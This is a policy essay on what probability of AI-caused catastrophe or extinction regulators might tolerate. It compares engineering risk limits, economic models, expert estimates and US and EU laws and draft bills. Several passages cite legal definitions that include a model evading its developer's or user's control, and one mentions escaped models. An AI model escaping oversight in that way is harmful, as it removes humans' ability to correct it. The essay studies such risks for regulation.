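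These answers are hard to turn into a single limit. If half refused a 1% risk, the other half either accepted it or weren't sure. But a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than aviation would cause in 50,000 years at its current rate. People's answers probably differed so much because only one question described large benefits. A regulator could get almost any limit it wanted by choosing which question to ask.

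American polls from September 2026 show which direction the public favours but don't give a numeric limit. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Turning such views into a limit is an old problem. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed methods for finding a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk and doubted that they would succeed.

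### Copying other industries

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from engineering standards and puts them on a logarithmic scale. The table converts some of them to yearly probabilities.

| Failure | Target probability per year |
|---|---|
| US home, gradual and local failure | 1 in 33,000 |
| US home, sudden and widespread collapse | 1 in 1.4 million |
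| US hospital, sudden and widespread collapse | 1 in 10 million |
| European concert hall | 1 in 10 million |
| Damage to a reactor core, United States | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage to a reactor core, France | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large release of radioactive material, France | 1 in 10 million |

The building standards are stricter when a failure would give less warning or spread further, and when more people depend on the building. An AI catastrophe could be sudden, widespread and deadly, so the same reasoning suggests a stricter limit than any in the table, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much stricter.

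These limits also apply to one building or reactor at a time. If Europe has 10,000 concert halls, each just meeting its target, one will collapse about every thousand years. Society can tolerate that because the other 9,999 remain. There is only one humanity, so a limit of one in ten million on extinction would mean something different. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed more strongly that other industries' limits may not apply to AI (0.82) than that AI regulators should use them (0.61).

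### Weighing growth against extinction

An economist can instead ask how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, starts with a simple rule. Society should keep using AI as long as

yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth in consumption

In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000, or about 6 times the $40,000 that a person consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Multiplying the chance of extinction by 6 gives 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so society should use the AI. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the result is 12%, and society should not use it at all. Jones made up the growth and extinction rates for illustration.

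Even in the first case, society should eventually stop. As people get richer, another dollar adds less to their lives, while another year of life becomes worth more. Once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the gain from further growth only equals the expected loss from extinction. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

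Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ expected welfare with AI if humanity survives)

The table shows the results if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, with and without a drop in the death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
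|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because people can enjoy consumption only up to a limit. Longer lives make a much larger difference because they offset the risk of death directly. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone might rationally accept a substantial chance of dying now in exchange for that.

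The results therefore depend mainly on γ and on whether AI would extend lives. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could lead to lower limits.

An economic model can also put a value on reducing a risk that is already below the limit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner acting in everyone's interest would give up a substantial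 share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible.

### What people in the field expect

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considers current risks low and that his warning concerns a future without proper safeguards. His figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's "low" rating for the models it had in July, which doesn't cover later models or those of other companies.

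Hubinger isn't an outlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so some must have given very high figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

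Most industrial limits are yearly rates, whereas these estimates cover a decade, a century or no stated period. Converting them requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If it is the same every year,

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/years)

Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% over ten years, converts to 1.05% a year, or about one in 95. The table shows other estimates converted the same way and compares them with the target for a European concert hall.

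| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk | Multiple of the concert-hall target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% | 10 years | 1 in 95 | 105,000 |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | 10 years (assumed) | 1 in 195 | 51,000 |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | 50 years (assumed) | 1 in 975 | 10,000 |
| Lowest estimate that Noetel cites, 2% | until 2100, about 75 years | 1 in 3,700 | 2,700 |

The last row covers catastrophes that may fall short of extinction, but every figure is far above the target for a building. Hubinger's figure is also over 100 times the American objective for reactor core damage, which usually kills nobody. On the British F-N line with a slope of 1, his figure is about eight billion times the limit for an event that kills everyone alive, a gap that no plausible correction to the estimates would close.

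Spreading the risk evenly over ten years is convenient but probably wrong. If the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, as Hubinger's remark about current risks suggests, the yearly risk is lower than 1.05% now and will be higher later. In the extreme case, a developer would take the whole 10% risk in the week it switched on a particular system. Averaging that risk over the decade would make the decision look about ten times safer than it was.

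If the risk recurs each year, society can also stop taking it. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and growth at 10%, a yearly risk of 1.05% would justify using AI for about four years, at a total risk of about 4%, and then stopping. In his second model, a single gamble with a 10% chance of extinction would exceed the 4.9% limit, so society should refuse it. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 10% but disagree about what to do, because one thinks it is spread over years and the other thinks it comes all at once.

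Of the four methods, a 10% risk could pass only under Jones's models. It would pass if γ is close to 1 or AI doubles life expectancy, and fail if γ is 2 or 3 and AI only speeds up growth. Anyone who defends a 10% risk on economic grounds should therefore have to explain why they expect AI to make lives much longer, or why people who are already rich would value more wealth so highly.

### The case for a very low limit and the cost of delay

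Zamalloa-Chion argues that a risk to everyone's life, with no second chance, calls for a much lower tolerance than the collapse of a skyscraper. The engineering standards support this, since most are strict enough that failures almost never happen. Engineers can find out why a building collapsed and change the rules, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to learn from it and no later generations. Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero if future people count almost as much as those alive today and AI doesn't lengthen lives.

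Zamalloa-Chion doesn't want very low limits to invite safety claims that nobody can check, and prefers abundant caution to perfectly calibrated estimates. This is sensible, but "abundant caution" doesn't give regulators a clear rule for deciding when a model may be released.

The strongest reason to accept some risk is that delaying AI may also lead to deaths. If AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, as in Jones's optimistic case, it would prevent 40 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. A one-year delay would then mean as many expected deaths as a 0.5% chance of extinction.

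On the same assumption, the benefit and harm of the ten-year delay in the Australian survey are surprisingly close. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% prevents 360 million expected deaths. The delay could also lead to up to 400 million deaths that AI would have prevented. But if AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth, that number would be 80 million and the delay would be clearly worthwhile. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats all deaths alike. Including later generations would favour the delay, because they could still benefit from AI that arrived ten years late but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

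Jones's limits are high partly because he models a choice between accepting the gamble and never using the technology. He notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds an option to pause to his model. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not. Delay also sacrifices less if AI systems that pose little danger can deliver many of the medical benefits in the meantime.

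Another objection to very low limits is that people tend to worry about the wrong risks. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to unlikely but vivid risks and to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies, and that it gives more weight to harm from acting than to harm from failing to act. Regulators will be blamed for approving a deadly model, but rarely for delaying a cure through caution. This is a good argument against demanding a limit of one in a trillion for every model. It has little force against the concerns of researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10%, because those probabilities aren't low.

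### Who should choose the number

Whoever chooses γ is deciding how much other people's lives are worth compared with their prosperity, so setting the limit is not a purely technical matter. Raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%, and no test of an AI model can show which value is right.

Developers know their models best, but they have a conflict of interest. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage to society is $500 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, which is less than it would earn from the release. If it sets its own limit, it has a strong reason to choose one above 1%.

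Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of limits (1.54), and strongly disagreed that companies should set them alone (−1.43). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). The public seems to share these doubts. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

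But developers who wait for somebody else to set the limit will still be releasing models in the meantime, under limits they haven't stated. Khlaaf and Myers West, who want democratic institutions to decide, object that governments without their own limit implicitly accept the one that companies choose. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a provisional limit, but that limit may become permanent. That may be why the experts also rejected letting companies set limits now and governments later (−1.03).

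A regulator is the more common choice to set the limit. Under the certification scheme that Levy and Perl propose, the public authority's limit would affect civil liability, so courts could hold a company to a number it didn't choose. But regulators can give in to lobbying, or relax a limit to help their own country's companies. When people in Noetel's survey had to choose, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42).

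Respondents preferred panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (0.66) than from researchers (1.43), and some feared that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave the estimates to experts, but deciding whether 20 more years of life are worth a 1% chance of catastrophe requires much less expertise. Unlike a survey, a panel of ordinary citizens could hear the estimates, consider the downsides of delay and work out how to reconcile a wish for aviation-level safety with a willingness to gamble for large benefits.

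A panel can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that calls this an "accountability sink", in which so many people share responsibility that no one can be held to it. A safer arrangement would have the panel recommend a limit and a named agency adopt it, enforce it and answer for the result.

Even a well-run national process would leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States accepted a 1% chance of extinction, the other 96% would bear that risk without a vote. This is the main argument for an international body, and the experts agreed that limits should be harmonised internationally (1.14).

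Such a body might find it hard to agree on a number. In Jones's model, people with very little have more to gain from growth, so they would accept more risk than people who are already comfortable. A poorer country might see a limit that suits Switzerland as a decision to keep it poor. The body would also need the power to stop developers in every country, because otherwise a strict limit could move the most dangerous work to wherever it didn't apply.

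## What laws and draft laws put into numbers

Apart from limits on training compute, most numbers in AI laws describe how large a catastrophe must be before the law covers it. They don't limit how likely a catastrophe may be. Several earlier agreements let the developer set both the size and the likelihood.

### Agreements that leave both numbers open

In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. A company can base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. It must explain its choice and give examples of intolerable situations. Companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below their thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can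 penalise a company for breaking the promise.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, is also voluntary. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and calls tolerance "highly contextual and application and use-case specific", which is close to the view that limits should be set for each use. Yet NIST also advises developers to stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present". Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so developers must still decide how large a chance would require them to stop.

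The EU AI Act is binding and defines risk much as ISO/IEC do, but it sets no figure for the probability or severity of harm from general-purpose models. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models, has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread through the products built on them. Developers must assess and reduce such risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

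### The European code's acceptance criteria

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter comes closer than the other instruments to requiring a risk tolerance. For each systemic risk, a company that signs must:

1. Define risk tiers that it can measure. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
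2. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty, and justify the method.
4. Proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise the company must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model.

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

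For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier for a model that can break into a small business and a higher one for a model that can break into a bank. If its model has reached only the lower tier, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. The code accepts verbal estimates, so the company could say that attacks are "unlikely". The Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's tiers and explanation, but it has no figure of its own to compare them with.

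The requirement to judge overall risk is hard to meet because a tier for cyberattacks can't be added to a tier for biological weapons. The two tiers measure different abilities. To combine them, a company would need estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths, which the code doesn't require.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does specify a size. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model would contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

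- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also contains a pre-AI baseline. It excludes information that people could find in "substantially similar form" somewhere other than an AI foundation model, so a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot.

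Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds they set themselves. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that would make an incident catastrophic. The law doesn't forbid the release of any model, however risky.

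New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and banned the deployment of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Changes agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 and removed the ban.

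### What a size without a likelihood does

A minimum size of harm determines which scenarios developers have to plan for and report on, but not when they have to stop. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help somebody kill 100 people. One estimates the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. If both publish a framework and follow it, both comply with California's law, although the first company's estimate of the risk is 10,000 times as high.

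The more careful company may even face more legal risk. If it promises to keep a risk below one in a million and then exceeds that limit, it has broken its own framework, whereas a promise only to "manage risk responsibly" gives the attorney general little to enforce. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Unless such requirements specify some minimum content, they encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

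Courts could read the missing probability into the word "material," which SB 53 doesn't define. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A judge who applied the same reasoning to AI might find a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths material, but not the same chance of 51 injuries. Another judge might require a substantial probability in either case. Developers wouldn't know which reading applied until somebody brought a case.

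The British benchmark for societal risk covers accidents of almost the same size as California's definition, 50 or more deaths, but it also includes a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. Adding a frequency to California's definition would turn it into a limit, though the one-in-5,000 figure from Canvey Island may not be right for AI. The limit would also need stricter frequencies for larger disasters, because the definition puts 51 serious injuries in the same class as human extinction.

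Counting only single incidents also leaves out harm that accumulates across many small ones. If a chatbot recommended wrong doses that killed 10,000 patients one at a time, none of the deaths would count. The Future of Life Institute's template bill avoids this by adding up deaths over twelve months.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the federal government adopt a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. Its proposal covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". A confidential draft bill based on these ideas reached congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October.

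The draft's general definition, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), repeats California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk." But the government would have to meet a higher standard to block a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media.

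"Imminent" limits how soon the harm may come, not how likely it is. Suppose a model adds a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. If nobody knows of a particular plot, the government might struggle to show that the danger is imminent. It could more easily block a model that a gang was about to use in an attack on 60 people. By the time the danger from a model with downloadable weights was imminent, it would usually be too late to recall the copies.

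The procedure would make blocking harder still. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from an outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

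The outside evaluators are a further weakness. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Stanciuc also reports that the evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

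An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a fuller defence by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He said that the figures came from California law and that the government could act even if they were not crossed, since companies would remain liable and existing national security powers would stay in place. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

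The concern about abuse is reasonable, but the draft takes figures that California uses to determine what a company must report and uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A high figure in California means the public loses some information, whereas a high figure in the draft could lead to deaths.

Cimino compared the procedure with emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical risks. Mowshowitz replies that under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. That law also has no 50-person minimum, so danger to one worker can be enough. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block an AI model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He notes that the government already did something similar with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that he thinks damaged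 relations with allies.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim objects that it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. But he says the draft has better provisions than its main rival on security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

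### Three rival bills

The main rival in October was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte announced on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Policy Gradients describes the July bill as narrower. It would take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, and would allow the government to suspend a model's development or deployment.

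By 4 December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised FRONTIER without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Who sets safety standards | How the government stops a model |
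|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Nobody | Commerce petitions a federal court |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | Nobody, at federal level | A new regulator in Commerce can block it |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The licensing regime | The regulator refuses approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Government staff inside companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary blocks release or orders an emergency halt |

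Hashim and colleagues report no maximum probability of catastrophe in any of the three bills. The omission would matter most under MONITOR, where an official would have to approve or reject every advanced model and so decide, at least privately, how much risk is too much. Unless the regulator published a figure, one official could reject a model at a risk of 1 in 1,000 while another approved one at 1 in 100.

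SAFE AI, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A developer might, for example, have to keep its models' scores on a set of tests from rising by more than a certain amount each quarter. Outsiders could check such a limit more easily than a probability of catastrophe, but it would control how fast the danger might grow without measuring how large it already was. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies might release several more generations of models by then.

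In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for binding federal standards written by the government, and for states to keep the right to go further. SAFE AI meets both requests, while the revised FRONTIER Act meets only the request about states.

### Proposals from researchers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar case in 2025. In a white paper they recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk, which Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise:

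- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- autonomous models
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The list is much broader than California's. Discrimination by a hiring tool, for instance, could affect millions of people without causing 50 deaths in one incident.

Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and monitor how close models are to them. They welcome Google's disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, but find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Food and drug companies can't be the only judges of their products' safety, and the researchers see little reason to treat AI companies differently.

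The researchers define a threshold as a measurable point at which dangerous scenarios "become possible", but they don't specify how likely those scenarios must be. A possible scenario could have a probability of one in a billion or one in ten, and a regulator might respond very differently to each. The researchers recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty, but this helps only once somebody has decided what to measure the margin from.

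The Oxford survey, which Schuett and colleagues ran with the OECD in autumn 2024, suggests that experts were undecided about numerical thresholds. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative or at least use numerical ranges, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share of neutral answers for any of the 98 statements. One participant in a parallel public consultation objected that no one knows how to determine the probability. The statement with the strongest support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2), and respondents also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46). It is hard to see how an outsider could verify a threshold of "acceptable risk" without a number or a specific test behind it.

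Respondents also opposed a single limit for all unacceptable risks (−0.67). Their view is closer to the European code, which has companies set separate tiers for each risk, than to California's single definition.

Private-sector respondents were less willing than others to connect capability thresholds to risk. They were roughly neutral about deriving one from the other (−0.08), while everyone else tended to favour it (0.70). They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and many of them may not have worked for AI developers, so the averages are weak evidence of what developers think. But if developers share these views, they are unlikely to publish a probability unless a regulator requires one.

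### Who could add the probability

Laws for older industries seldom specify a probability. American aviation rules require only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion comes from the FAA's guidance. Britain's figure of one in 5,000 likewise comes from HSE's policy. Regulators can revise such figures as evidence improves, without waiting for a legislature to act.

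AI rules already contain words that could be translated in the same way, such as "material" in California and "acceptable" in the European code. No regulator appears to have set a maximum probability of catastrophe for general-purpose models, either by defining these words or by other means. The European Commission could propose a figure in guidance, at first perhaps only for the biological scenario, where experts have at least made forecasts. An American regulator could do the same if Congress gave it the power to set standards, as SAFE AI would. Anthropic's draft would rule this out, because it never lets the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model.
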